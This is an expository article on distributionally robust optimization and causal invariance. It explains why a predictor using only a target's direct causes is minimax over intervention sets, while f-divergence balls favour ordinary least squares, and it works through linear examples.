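# Causal invariance as a special case of distributionally robust optimization

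## What are distributionally robust optimization and causal invariance?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a branch of mathematical optimization for making decisions whose outcomes depend on an unknown probability distribution. The decision-maker specifies a set of distributions that might be the true one, finds each possible decision's highest expected loss over that set, and chooses the decision for which this loss is smallest. The decision can be an order quantity or a portfolio. In machine learning, it is usually a predictor, a function that guesses a target from measured features.

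Causal invariance is the idea, from econometrics and statistics, that the relation between a variable and its direct causes stays the same when something disturbs other parts of the system. For example, rainfall affects the size of a harvest, which in turn affects the price of grain. If a government fixes the price by decree, the price no longer reflects the harvest, but rain still affects the harvest as before. Predictions of the harvest based on rainfall alone will therefore be as accurate after the decree as before it. Using the price as well will make them more accurate while the market is free, but may make them much less accurate afterwards.

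Choosing the rainfall-only predictor gives up some accuracy now for protection against a bad case later, and DRO makes the same kind of trade. Under fairly mild conditions, a predictor that uses only the direct causes of its target is an exact solution to a DRO problem, provided the problem's set of distributions includes every one that disturbances elsewhere in the system can produce. Most work on DRO uses quite different sets, which can lead to quite different predictors.

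### The DRO problem and the usual balls

Let X stand for the features, Y for the target, h for a predictor and ℓ for a loss function, for example squared error. The set 𝒫 of distributions under consideration is the *ambiguity set*; other authors write uncertainty set, perturbation set or robustness set. The DRO problem is

minimize over h:  sup { E_P[ ℓ(Y, h(X)) ] : P ∈ 𝒫 }

where "sup", the supremum, is the largest value or the limit that the values approach. The quantity to the right of the colon is the *worst-case risk* of h. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, place the problem between two older ones. Stochastic programming minimizes the expected loss under a single distribution that it treats as known. Robust optimization drops probabilities altogether and guards against the worst single value that the data could take.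 Ordinary training of a predictor is stochastic programming with the training distribution P0, also called the *nominal distribution*, and it is what DRO reduces to when 𝒫 contains P0 and nothing else.

Early ambiguity sets contained every distribution with a given mean and variance, or with a few other specified moments. Very different distributions can share these moments, so the sets include implausible ones even when there is plenty of data to rule them out. Much of the later work instead uses balls, where 𝒫 contains every distribution within some *radius* r of P0. The shape of the ball depends on how distance is measured.

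An *f-divergence* compares P with P0 through the ratio dP/dP0, the factor by which P raises or lowers the weight of each outcome. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and average it:

D_f(P, P0) = ∫ f(dP/dP0) dP0,  ball: { P : D_f(P, P0) ≤ r }

The Kullback-Leibler divergence uses f(s) = s log s − s + 1, and the Pearson χ² divergence uses f(s) = (s − 1)². A distribution in such a ball reweights the training data. If P0 puts weight 1/n on each of n records, P can put more weight on some and less on others, but it cannot put weight on a record outside the data. Doubling the weight of half the records and deleting the other half gives a distribution whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from P0 is log 2, about 0.69. A few choices of f, such as the one behind total variation distance, do allow distributions with mass outside the training data, but much of the literature adds a condition to exclude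 them. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) treats the restriction as a drawback of balls of the Kullback-Leibler kind, because they exclude too many relevant distributions.

A *Wasserstein ball* does admit new records. It starts from a *transport cost*, the price of moving a unit of probability from one value to another. Kuhn and his co-authors picture two piles of sand, where the distance between the piles is the cost of the cheapest plan for shovelling one into the shape of the other. With a metric d on data points and an exponent p ≥ 1,

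W_p(P, P0) = inf ( E[ d(Z, Z0)^p ] )^(1/p),  ball: { P : W_p(P, P0) ≤ r }

where the infimum runs over all joint distributions of a pair (Z, Z0) in which Z has distribution P and Z0 has distribution P0. Each such joint distribution is a shovelling plan. A member of the ball looks like the training data with the points displaced. Shifting every record by the same vector of length r uses up the whole radius, and with p = 1 so does carrying a single far-off record a distance of up to n·r while the rest stay put. At radius zero only the training data remains. On a bounded domain, once the radius reaches the largest distance between any two points, the ball contains every distribution concentrated on a single point, and the problem becomes classical robust optimization, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) points out.

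Both balls are suited to handling estimation error. The sample is finite, so the true distribution is probably close to the empirical one but not equal to it. Kuhn and colleagues describe how, as data accumulates, the nominal distribution converges to the true one, the user lets the radius shrink to zero, and the DRO problem becomes an ordinary stochastic program. But more data from the free market doesn't help the farmer who worries about a price decree. One can hold the radius fixed to guard against a real change in the distribution, and then it matters a good deal which changes the ball contains.

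### Causal models, interventions and invariance

To describe changes by their source one needs a model of where the data comes from. The standard one is the *structural causal model*. Visentin and Cheridito (2025), in *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows*, define it as a list of assignments, one per variable,

X_i := f_i(X_pa(i), U_i)

in which pa(i) are the *parents* of variable i, meaning its direct causes, and the U_i are independent noise terms. Arrows from parents to children form a graph without cycles. The sign ":=" matters, because the right-hand side produces the left-hand side and one may not rearrange the equation as in algebra. Each assignment is a *mechanism*. Equivalently, the joint distribution is a product of conditional distributions, one for each variable given its parents, and one can swap a single factor while keeping the rest.

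An *intervention* changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others as they were. A *hard* intervention, such as the price decree, replaces a variable's assignment with a constant or a random draw unrelated to the variable's parents. A *soft* intervention changes how the variable responds to its parents without cutting it off from them, as a new tax on grain might. A *shift* intervention is a mild soft intervention that adds a term to the assignment, such as a fixed surcharge on the price.

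Data often comes from several sources that differ in this way, such as countries, periods or experiments. Each source is called an *environment*. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, distinguishes the observed environments from the much larger class in which a predictor may have to work. For example, the data may come from ten countries, but the predictor may have to work in every country in the world. A set S of features is *invariant* over a class of environments if the conditional distribution of Y given the features in S is the same in all of them.

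The parents of Y have this property over any class of environments that leaves the mechanism of Y unchanged. Given its parents, Y depends only on its own assignment and noise, and neither has changed. Bühlmann, who calls the proof trivial, does not need a full causal model. Only the assignment for Y has to be structural, and the features may have almost any joint distribution, but the noise in Y must be independent of the parents. If a hidden variable affects both Y and one of its observed causes, then an intervention on that cause can alter the conditional distribution of Y given the features, even though the mechanism of Y is unchanged. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, build their theory around this harder case.

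The *causal predictor* is the best predictor that uses only the parents of Y. Its *intervention set*, in the form that Visentin and Cheridito give, contains every distribution in which Y has the same conditional distribution given its parents as in training and the parents take only values they could take in training. Everything else may change, so an effect of Y may be strongly correlated with Y, independent of it or negatively correlated with it. The set has no radius, and some of its members are far from the training distribution by any common measure of distance. An f-divergence or Wasserstein ball of positive radius will generally contain distributions in which the mechanism of Y has changed a little, which the intervention set excludes, so in general neither set contains the other.

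### A three-variable example

The smallest model that shows the conflict has one cause X1, the target Y and one effect X2:

X1 := N1

Y := X1 + N_Y

X2 := Y + N2

The three noises N1, N_Y and N2 are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Consider linear predictors b1·X1 + b2·X2 under squared error. Substituting the assignments into the prediction error gives

Y − b1·X1 − b2·X2 = (1 − b1 − b2)·N1 + (1 − b2)·N_Y − b2·N2

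and since the noises are independent with variance 1, the expected square is the sum of the squared coefficients:

training risk = (1 − b1 − b2)² + (1 − b2)² + b2²

For any b2, setting b1 = 1 − b2 makes the first term zero, and the sum of the other two is smallest at b2 = 0.5. Least squares therefore gives (0.5, 0.5), with a risk of 0.5. The causal predictor has b2 = 0, so b1 = 1, and its risk is 1, the variance of N_Y.

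| Predictor | b1 | b2 | Training risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on both features | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best predictor from the effect X2 alone | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Causal predictor (X1 alone) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant zero | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In training, the effect X2 predicts Y better than the cause X1 does. X2 contains N_Y, the part of Y that X1 cannot predict, and least squares uses the difference X2 − X1 = N_Y + N2 to recover half of it. The risks in the table are exact, with no sampling error, so more training data would not change their ranking.

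Suppose a soft intervention reverses the effect of Y on X2, so that X2 := −Y + N2. The conditional mean of Y given both features changes from 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 to 0.5·X1 − 0.5·X2. The pair {X1, X2} is therefore not invariant, and a predictor that keeps the old coefficients now has a risk of 3.5. The conditional distribution of Y given X1 does not change, so the causal predictor still has a risk of 1. X2 is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts the target in training through a real relation that an intervention can change.

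Invariance alone does not identify the parents of Y. Bühlmann notes that his proposition does not establish which other sets of features might be invariant. In the example, if interventions are only on X2, then Y has the same distribution in every environment, so the empty set of features is also invariant. It corresponds to the constant predictor in the last row of the table, which is stable but not very useful. A predictor needs to be accurate as well as stable, and worst-case risk measures both.

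### Where the two traditions met

Causal invariance is the older of the two ideas. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo asked why relations that fit economic data well so often broke down on new data. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) compared them to the relation between the pressure on a car's throttle and its top speed, measured on a flat, dry road. That relation is accurate enough to drive by, but it can fail as soon as any working part of the car changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little *autonomy*, a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. The laws of friction have a great deal of autonomy, because they describe one part of the mechanism whatever happens in the others. Many economists regard the monograph as the founding document of modern econometrics, as Hoover (2012) recounts in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric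 Thought*.

His definition relies on something close to an ambiguity set, a class of structures that the economy might have. A relation is more autonomous when it holds in a larger portion of that class. He called relations derived by combining others *confluent*. They never have more autonomy than the relations they combine, and usually have less. The least-squares rule (0.5, 0.5) is confluent because it draws on the assignments for both Y and X2. His definition doesn't measure how large the loss becomes where a relation fails, which DRO does measure.

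Operations research came to worst-case problems by a different route. In 1958 Herbert Scarf worked out how much stock a newsvendor should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand, and the field commonly credits him with the first DRO problem. Allen Soyster proposed robust optimization without probabilities in 1973, but according to Kuhn and colleagues, researchers neglected his idea until the late 1990s. In the 2000s and 2010s, researchers turned to optimizing against the worst distribution in a ball around a nominal one.

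Statisticians and machine-learning researchers then connected the two ideas. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) proved that prediction from an invariant set of features is optimal in an adversarial setting, and observed that the parents of the target are such a set when interventions fall only on other variables. Meinshausen (2018) discussed the connection in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*, and Peter Bühlmann devoted his Neyman Lecture to it the same year. The published lecture states that, in a linear model, the causal coefficients are the b that minimize the largest value of E[(Y − X·b)²] over all environments that neither act directly on Y nor change its mechanism. Bühlmann saw this as attractive because one can think about causes as the solution of a risk problem and perhaps avoid some of the difficulty of searching for a causal graph.

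Visentin and Cheridito go further and describe optimization over functions of the parents as a way of doing DRO. Taken literally, this is hard to dispute but not very informative, because an ambiguity set may be any family of distributions, so an intervention set qualifies by definition. Worse, almost any predictor solves some DRO problem. In the three-variable example, if 𝒫 contains only the distribution in which N2 has variance 9, the solution is (0.9, 0.1), a predictor that nobody has a reason to care about.

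Causal structure also affects the worst-case problem only through the set of distributions. Christiansen and colleagues show this by taking a model with the same structure as the example and rewriting it so that X2 is no longer an effect of Y and a hidden variable affects both. The two versions have the same training distribution and produce the same distributions when X2 is shifted. Any DRO problem over those distributions therefore has the same solutions, whichever version is true. Christiansen and colleagues therefore treat the causal model as a technical device for describing test distributions, much as one might otherwise use a ball, and do not require its other causal claims to be correct.

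Calling causal invariance a "special case" could therefore be only a remark about notation. To make it a substantive result, one has to fix the uncertainty set in advance, based on a description of what can change, and show that the best of all predictors, including those that may use the effects of Y, needs only the parents of Y. The result would be more informative if the balls used in practice as uncertainty sets sometimes led to the same predictor, or if one could show why they do not.

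## Why does the causal predictor solve a worst-case problem?

A predictor can use the effects of Y, and doing so helps in training. But Visentin and Cheridito prove that no predictor, even one that uses these effects, has a smaller worst-case risk over the whole intervention set than the causal predictor. The causal predictor is therefore *minimax*, meaning that it has the smallest possible worst-case risk.

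### The theorem and its proof

Write X_pa for the parents of Y, X_rest for the other features and 𝓘 for the intervention set. Let h* be a function of the parents that has the smallest expected loss under the training distribution P0 among all functions of the parents. Then for every predictor h, including those that use X_rest,

sup { E_P[ ℓ(Y, h*(X_pa)) ] : P ∈ 𝓘 }  ≤  sup { E_P[ ℓ(Y, h(X)) ] : P ∈ 𝓘 }

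Ordinary training on P0, using only the parents of Y as features, gives h*. Anyone who knows the parents can thus solve this DRO problem without computing a supremum and without data from any other distribution in the set. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* proved the result for squared loss and continuous predictors. Visentin and Cheridito extend it to general losses and to several targets, as long as no target is a cause of another target's cause. Under absolute error, for example, h* is the median of Y given its parents instead of the mean.

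For any rival predictor h and any distribution P in the set, the proof constructs a new distribution P′. Under P′, the parents and Y have the same joint distribution as under P. X_rest has the same marginal distribution as under P, but is independent of the parents and Y.

P′ belongs to the intervention set, because the parents and Y have the same joint distribution under P′ as under P. Now fix X_rest at some value z. The rival becomes a function of the parents alone, and z carries no information about Y. At each value x of the parents, h*(x) is the prediction with the smallest expected loss, so the rival's expected loss at x is at least as large. Averaging over x and z gives

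E_P′[ ℓ(Y, h(X)) ]  ≥  E_P[ ℓ(Y, h*(X_pa)) ]

So for every distribution P in the set, the set also contains a P′ under which the rival does no better than h* does under P. The rival's worst-case risk over the set is therefore at least as large as that of h*. The rival may still do better than h* under P itself, as least squares does on the training distribution.

Training selects h* for its *average* loss, but the proof requires h* to be best at each value of the parents. For this step, Visentin and Cheridito use a standard lemma, the interchangeability principle, which states that a function free to take any value at any point minimizes an average loss only if it minimizes the loss at almost every point. The lemma does not cover predictors restricted to straight lines. If Y := X1² + noise, the best line depends on the distribution of X1, so an intervention on X1 changes which line is best.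 The linear predictors in the three-variable example avoid this problem because the mechanism of Y is itself linear.

### The three-variable example

Suppose an intervention makes X2 independent of X1 and Y. The error of a linear predictor is then (1 − b1)·X1 + N_Y − b2·X2, and its risk is

(1 − b1)² + 1 + b2²·E[X2²]

No choice of coefficients brings this below 1, the risk of the causal predictor (1, 0).

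If the intervention sets X2 to a constant t, as the price decree does, least squares has a risk of 1.25 + t²/4. This is 1.25 at t = 0, the training mean of X2, and 5.25 at t = 4. Applying the proof's construction to the training distribution is equivalent to shuffling the X2 column of the data. X2 keeps its training variance of 3, but the risk of least squares rises from 0.5 to 2, which is no better than always predicting zero. The causal predictor has a risk of 1 in all these cases.

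Worst cases may be rare, so average performance matters too. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* compares the two predictors on average in a model like the example, in which X2 := γ·Y + noise and γ varies at random from one data source to the next. If γ has mean zero, regression on the pooled training data is on average no better than the invariant predictor, and usually worse. If its mean is not zero, which predictor is better depends on how much γ varies. Suppose that in the example, where γ = 1 in training, future values of γ have mean 1 and variance s². The average risk of the least-squares rule (0.5, 0.5) is then 0.5 + 0.5·s², so the causal predictor does better on average only when s is above 1. For a normal distribution with s = 1, the effect of Y on X2 changes sign about one time in six. A user who expects γ to vary less than this gives up average accuracy by choosing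 the causal predictor.

Visentin and Cheridito found the same pattern in simulations. They generated a random linear model with ten variables, two of them targets, and repeatedly replaced the mechanism of one randomly chosen non-target variable. When the replacements were close to the original mechanisms, the extra information helped the regression on all the features. As the replacements became more drastic, its worst-case error rose rapidly, while that of the causal regression stayed level. The difference was smaller in the typical case, and they concede that non-causal predictors can still be close to optimal where shifts are mild.

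### Which conditional distribution stays fixed

The proof uses only one fact about the parents, namely that the conditional distribution of Y given them is the same throughout the set. It would work for any other features with this property. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* accordingly states its theorem for an arbitrary set S of features, causal or not, with an ambiguity set of distributions that keep Y given S as it was in training. In the three-variable example there are four choices of S, and each gives a different minimax predictor:

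| What stays as in training | Minimax predictor | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| Y given X1 and X2 | 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 | 0.5 |
| Y given X2 | 0.67·X2 | 0.67 |
| Y given X1 | X1 | 1 |
| Y on its own | 0 | 2 |

So ordinary least squares also solves a DRO problem with a very large ambiguity set. That set describes *covariate shift*, the common assumption in machine learning that the distribution of the features may change while the target's relation to all of them stays the same.

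The causal model gives a reason for choosing one row over another. An intervention on X2 changes the distribution of Y given X2 and of Y given both features. An intervention on X1 changes the distribution of Y and of Y given X2. Only the distribution of Y given X1 stays the same under both kinds of intervention. But if nothing intervenes on X2, the distribution of Y given both features is invariant too, and least squares has a risk of 0.5 in every member of the set. A farmer who is sure that the grain market will stay free, and worries only about unusual weather, should keep using the price.

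*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* therefore looks for the set of features that predicts Y best among the sets that appear invariant in the training data, rather than for the parents of Y. This set may include an effect of Y. The risk is that the set may not be invariant in the test environment, since invariance can be tested only across the training environments.

### What fails without each assumption

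**The mechanism of Y must stay the same.** Suppose a plant disease reduces the harvest regardless of rainfall, so that Y := X1 + δ + N_Y for some unknown number δ. The causal predictor then has a risk of 1 + δ², while least squares has a risk of 0.5 + δ²/4, because the change in Y also shifts its effect X2 but not X1. The predictor that reports X2, with coefficients (0, 1), has a risk of 1 for every δ. If δ can be arbitrarily large, every other linear predictor has a higher worst-case risk. Interventions on the target can thus make it minimax to use the effect and ignore the cause, which is the opposite of the theorem's conclusion.

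**Y and its parents must have no hidden common cause.** *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a hidden variable H influences a feature X and the target Y, and an intervention shifts H by t. The direct effect of X on Y is 1 and is assumed to be known. Using it as the regression coefficient gives a larger error at every value of t, including zero, than ordinary least squares or two related methods fitted to the same training data.

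A simpler model shows how this can happen. Let H, N_X and N_Y be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

X := H + N_X

Y := X + 2·H + N_Y

Least squares gives X a coefficient of 2, because X also carries information about H. After a shift of H by t, a predictor b·X has a risk of

(3 − b)²·(1 + t²) + (1 − b)² + 1

which is 3 + t² for least squares and 5 + 4t² for the direct effect. A coefficient of 3 cancels H completely and has a risk of 5 for every t, so it is never worse than the direct effect either. The assignment for Y has not changed in any of this. But H is not among the features, so for the purposes of prediction it is part of the noise in Y, and the intervention has changed the distribution of that noise. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that direct causal effects protect against interventions on X and not against arbitrary perturbations.

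The result is different if the intervention instead sets X to a constant x, which breaks the link between X and H. The direct effect then has a risk of 5 for every x, while least squares has a risk of 5 + x². With a hidden common cause, the best predictor from the parents in training (2·X) therefore differs from the function in the assignment for Y (X). Visentin and Cheridito exclude this problem by requiring independent noise terms.

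**The parents must stay within their training support,** meaning the range of values that can occur in training. Suppose that annual rainfall was between 300 and 900 millimetres in every training year. Below 200 millimetres, crops might fail completely or merely shrink. Both mechanisms would produce the same training data, so the data can't determine what to predict for a year with 100 millimetres. Visentin and Cheridito added this condition explicitly and remark that the earlier theorem also needs it. The condition can be dropped under stronger assumptions about the mechanism, such as linearity, because a linear function's values on an interval determine it everywhere. Christiansen and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently flexible classes of functions, some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

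The support condition is slightly too weak. If X1 has a continuous distribution, changing h* only at X1 = 3 does not affect its training risk, because that value has probability zero. But the altered predictor fails every time under a hard intervention that sets X1 to 3. Requiring the predictor and the mechanism to be continuous fixes this.

**The set must contain interventions that disconnect the other features from Y.** The proof relies on P′, and if the set has no such member, another predictor may safely use X_rest. The intervention must break the dependence, but it need not produce large values. Setting X2 to 0, its most ordinary value, breaks the dependence completely. Adding 5 to X2 produces values far outside the usual range, but X2 still rises and falls with Y. If the only interventions are shifts up to some fixed size, giving X2 a little weight still lowers the worst-case risk.

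### Starting from interventions instead of a divergence

Christiansen and colleagues define the ambiguity set by a list of interventions on a structural causal model instead of a distance from P0. The model can include hidden common causes. Each intervention modifies the model, and the ambiguity set contains the distributions that the modified models produce.

The target in their model is Y := f(X) + ξ, where f is the *causal function* and ξ is noise with mean zero. A hidden variable may influence both X and ξ. Interventions may change how X arises, but not f or the distribution of ξ, which rules out a shift of H like the one in *Anchor regression*. The risk of any predictor h then splits into three terms:

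E[(Y − h(X))²] = E[(f(X) − h(X))²] + Var(ξ) + 2·E[ξ·(f(X) − h(X))]

For h = f, only the middle term, Var(ξ), remains, and it is the same under every intervention. Another predictor can have a lower risk only if the last term is negative, which requires X to carry information about ξ. Christiansen and colleagues call an intervention *confounding-removing* if it makes X independent of the hidden variable. Under such an intervention the last term is zero, so no predictor has a risk below Var(ξ). So f is minimax whenever the set of interventions includes at least one that is confounding-removing.

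This argument seems to require much less than the proof by Visentin and Cheridito, who use a disconnected P′ for every P. Because the noise here is additive, f has the same risk under every distribution in the set. To prove that f minimizes the worst-case risk, it is therefore enough to find one distribution under which no other predictor has lower risk. In their theorem, the noise may depend on the parents, so the causal predictor's risk can vary over the set.

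Even when f is not minimax, any predictor whose worst-case risk is no larger than that of f differs from it by a mean square of at most 4·Var(ξ) under every intervention in the set. The case for choosing such a predictor over f also depends on specifying the interventions correctly. Christiansen and colleagues show that the predictor remains at least as good as f in the worst case if the true set contains only some of the specified interventions. It can be worse than f if the true set contains others.

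Even so, f may still be impossible to learn from the training data. Suppose the noises in the model with X := H + N_X are normal. The model Y := 2·X + noise, with no hidden variable and a noise variance of 3, then produces the same joint distribution of X and Y. If interventions set X to arbitrary values, the minimax coefficient is 1 in the first model and 2 in the second, and no amount of training data can distinguish the two models. Christiansen and colleagues use the term *distribution generalization* only when a single predictor is close to minimax in every model that fits the training distribution. The theorem of Visentin and Cheridito avoids the difficulty only because it assumes that the parents are known and that there are no hidden common causes.

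### Invariant, minimax and uniquely minimax

Informal accounts often fail to distinguish between the causal predictor being invariant, being minimax, and being the only minimax predictor. Bühlmann, for example, writes the causal parameter as *equal to* the solution of the worst-case problem, while the theorem establishes only that the causal predictor is *among* the solutions. The equality is correct for linear models with interventions of unlimited strength, but in other settings the causal predictor can have some of these properties without the others.

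An invariant predictor is not always minimax. When interventions fall only on X2, the constant predictor is also invariant, but its worst-case risk is 2 instead of 1. A predictor can also be minimax when the distribution of Y given its features is not invariant. This happens in the model with the hidden variable H if the ambiguity set contains the training distribution and one distribution in which X is drawn independently of H. The mean of Y given X changes from 2·X in training to X after the intervention, so the conditional distribution is not invariant. The direct effect is still minimax, with a risk of 5 under both distributions.

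The causal predictor is not always the only minimax solution. Suppose the ambiguity set in the three-variable example contains only the training distribution and the one in which X2 is set to 0. The causal predictor and X1 + X2/3 are then both minimax, with a worst-case risk of 1. X1 + X2/3 matches the causal predictor's risk after the intervention and has a lower risk, 0.67, in training, so there is no reason to prefer the causal predictor over this set. Adding a distribution in which X2 is set to 2 removes the tie, because X1 + X2/3 then has a risk of 1.44. For linear predictors in general, Christiansen and colleagues prove that f is the unique solution if the interventions produce unbounded variation in every direction of the feature space, because any error in a coefficient then leads to unbounded risk.

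The full intervention set of Visentin and Cheridito does not guarantee uniqueness either. The causal predictor is the only minimax predictor in the three-variable example, at least among continuous predictors, because the noise in Y has the same variance for every value of X1. Suppose instead that harvests are more erratic in dry years than in wet ones. The worst case for the causal predictor is then a long run of dry years, and another predictor that is slightly wrong only in wet years has the same worst-case risk. If the noise variance grows without limit over the support of the parents, every predictor has an infinite worst-case risk under squared loss, so every predictor is minimax and the theorem holds trivially.

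## Why do f-divergence balls ignore which features are causes?

The causal predictor is minimax over the intervention set because every distribution in that set keeps the relation between Y and its parents. An f-divergence ball limits only the total amount of reweighting, so any record can gain or lose weight, even if this changes that relation. In the worst case, the extra weight goes to the records with the largest losses, whatever caused those losses.

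### Only the distribution of the loss matters

Let L = ℓ(Y, h(X)) be the loss of a fixed predictor h. A distribution P in the ball corresponds to a weight w = dP/dP0, which averages 1 under P0, and the expected loss under P is the average of w·L under P0. Suppose two equally likely records have the same loss but different weights. Replacing both weights with their average leaves the expected loss unchanged and, because f is convex, cannot increase the divergence. So we can find the worst case by searching only among weights that are functions of L, which means the features matter only through their effect on L.

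For the Kullback-Leibler ball a short calculation gives the worst case itself. Take any λ > 0 and let P_λ be the distribution that reweights P0 in proportion to exp(L/λ). Writing out the definitions gives, for every P in the ball,

KL(P, P_λ) = KL(P, P0) − E_P[L]/λ + log E_P0[ exp(L/λ) ]

The left-hand side is never negative and KL(P, P0) is at most r, so

E_P[L]  ≤  λ·r + λ·log E_P0[ exp(L/λ) ]

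This bound holds for every λ, and P_λ reaches it if its own divergence from P0 is exactly r. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the smallest of the bounds is exact at every positive radius for losses that, like squared error, are never negative:

sup { E_P[L] : KL(P, P0) ≤ r }  =  inf over λ > 0 of { λ·r + λ·log E_P0[ exp(L/λ) ] }

This is the *dual form* of the worst-case risk. It replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number. Other f-divergences need a second number η and the *conjugate* f*(t) = sup { t·s − f(s) : s ≥ 0 }:

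inf over λ ≥ 0 and η of { η + λ·r + E_P0[ λ·f*((L − η)/λ) ] }

For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, f*(t) = exp(t) − 1. The best η is then λ·log E_P0[exp(L/λ)], as *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) notes, and substituting it gives back the one-number formula. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) simplify the dual for a family that includes the χ² divergence, so that only losses above η contribute. They interpret this to mean that guarding against every distribution in the ball amounts to controlling the predictor's largest training losses.

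Each of these formulas averages some function of L under P0. Two predictors whose losses have the same distribution in training therefore have the same worst-case risk at every radius, even if one uses only causes of Y and the other only its effects.

### Least squares wins at every radius

Suppose the three noises in the three-variable example are normal. The error of a linear predictor b1·X1 + b2·X2 is then normal with mean zero, and its variance v is the training risk.

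For a normal error e with this variance, E[exp(e²/λ)] equals (1 − 2v/λ)^(−1/2) if λ > 2v and is infinite otherwise. Put this into the dual form and write λ = v·t:

worst-case risk  =  v · inf over t > 2 of { t·r − (t/2)·log(1 − 2/t) }  =  v · c(r)

The factor c(r) depends on the radius but not on the predictor. We can also derive it directly, because reweighting a centred normal distribution in proportion to exp(e²/λ) produces another centred normal distribution with a larger variance. If the variance grows by a factor c, the divergence is (c − 1 − log c)/2, so c(r) is the solution above 1 of c − 1 − log c = 2r, and it is finite at every radius.

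| Predictor | Training risk | Worst case, r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.57 | 3.47 |
| X2 alone (0, 0.67) | 0.67 | 1.18 | 2.10 | 4.62 |
| Causal predictor (1, 0) | 1 | 1.77 | 3.15 | 6.94 |
| Constant zero | 2 | 3.54 | 6.29 | 13.87 |

In every column, the predictors rank in the same order as their training risks, and least squares is optimal at every radius. The same holds for other f-divergences. The loss of any linear predictor is v·Z², where Z is standard normal, so its worst-case risk is v times the worst-case mean of Z². For the Pearson χ² ball, that mean is 1 + √(2r) when r is at most 2. For a total variation ball, it is infinite, so the problem does not determine which predictor to choose.

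Duchi and Namkoong prove the general result for jointly normal data. Nonlinear predictors do not help either. Given both features, Y is normally distributed around the least-squares prediction, so moving the prediction away from that centre makes the error more likely to exceed any given size. Duchi and Namkoong say that in cases like this the robust solution coincides with the true parameter of a well-specified model. In the three-variable example, that "true parameter" is (0.5, 0.5), which correctly describes how Y depends on both features in training but is not the mechanism that generates Y.

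A ball large enough to include distributions in which X2 no longer tracks Y can still favour least squares over the causal predictor. Shuffling the X2 column gives a distribution with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 1.45 from P0, under which least squares has a risk of 2 and the causal predictor a risk of 1. But the ball of radius 1.45 also contains a distribution in which N_Y has variance 5.63 instead of 1. The causal predictor has a risk of 5.63 under that distribution, while the worst-case risk of least squares over the whole ball is only 2.81. The intervention set excludes this distribution because an intervention on the features cannot change the variance of N_Y.

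The weakness of least squares under interventions therefore carries over. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) finds the same weakness in another linear model, where a predictor of one attribute receives signals from both that attribute and a second, causally related attribute. The predictor with the smallest training loss uses both signals, so intervening on the second attribute can make its predictions worse.

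### Two models with one joint distribution

The normal example might look like a special case. A more general argument needs no formula for the worst case. Call the model used so far the *effect model*, because X2 is an effect of Y. In the following *cause model*, X2 is a cause of Y:

X1 := N1

X2 := X1 + M2

Y := (X1 + X2)/2 + M_Y

The noises are independent and normal with mean zero. Their variances are 1 for N1, 2 for M2 and 1/2 for M_Y. In the harvest example, X2 might now be the amount of fertilizer, which farmers adjust to the rainfall, instead of the price of grain.

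Both models give X1, X2 and Y variances of 1, 3 and 2. The covariance is 1 between X1 and X2, 1 between X1 and Y, and 2 between X2 and Y in both models. These numbers determine a normal distribution with mean zero, so the two models have the same joint distribution. They therefore have the same f-divergence ball at every radius, and the same solution.

The best predictor under interventions on the features nevertheless differs. In the effect model it is (1, 0). In the cause model X1 and X2 are both parents of Y, so it is (0.5, 0.5). Suppose an intervention sets X2 to 4:

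| | Risk of X1 alone | Risk of (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect model | 1 | 5.25 |
| Cause model | 4.75 | 0.5 |

Leaving out a cause can thus do about as much harm as including an effect. A rule such as "use fewer features to be safe" would fail in the cause model just as least squares fails in the effect model. Deciding whether to use X2 requires information about how X2 arises, which P0 does not contain.

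If the noise is not Gaussian, two such models may have different joint distributions, which some causal discovery methods exploit. But an f-divergence ball does not use this difference, because its worst case still depends only on the losses. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) accordingly contrasts sets of distributions defined by a distance chosen in advance with sets defined by interventions on observed or hidden variables.

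### Classification

In classification the result is stronger, because it needs no assumption about the distribution of the data. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, consider the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, so that the expected loss R(h) is the error rate. Their ambiguity set is an f-divergence ball whose members put no weight outside the training support. Write R_adv(h) for the worst-case error rate. Their theorem states that if R_adv(h1) < 1, then for any other classifier h2

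R_adv(h1) < R_adv(h2)  if and only if  R(h1) < R(h2)

If R_adv(h1) = 1, every classifier with an error rate at least as high also has a worst-case error rate of 1.

The proof uses the averaging argument from above. Because the loss takes only two values, the worst-case weights need only two values as well, one for records the classifier gets right and one for records it gets wrong. The worst-case error rate then depends only on the training error rate, and the rest of the proof shows that the two rise together. At a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.5, training error rates of 5%, 10% and 20% become worst-case rates of about 38%, 50% and 66%.

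Suppose a classifier that uses a spurious feature errs on 5% of the training distribution, and one that uses only causes errs on 10%. The classifier with the spurious feature has the lower worst-case error rate at every radius below log 20, about 3. At larger radii both have a worst-case rate of 100%, so the classifier that uses only causes does no better at any radius.

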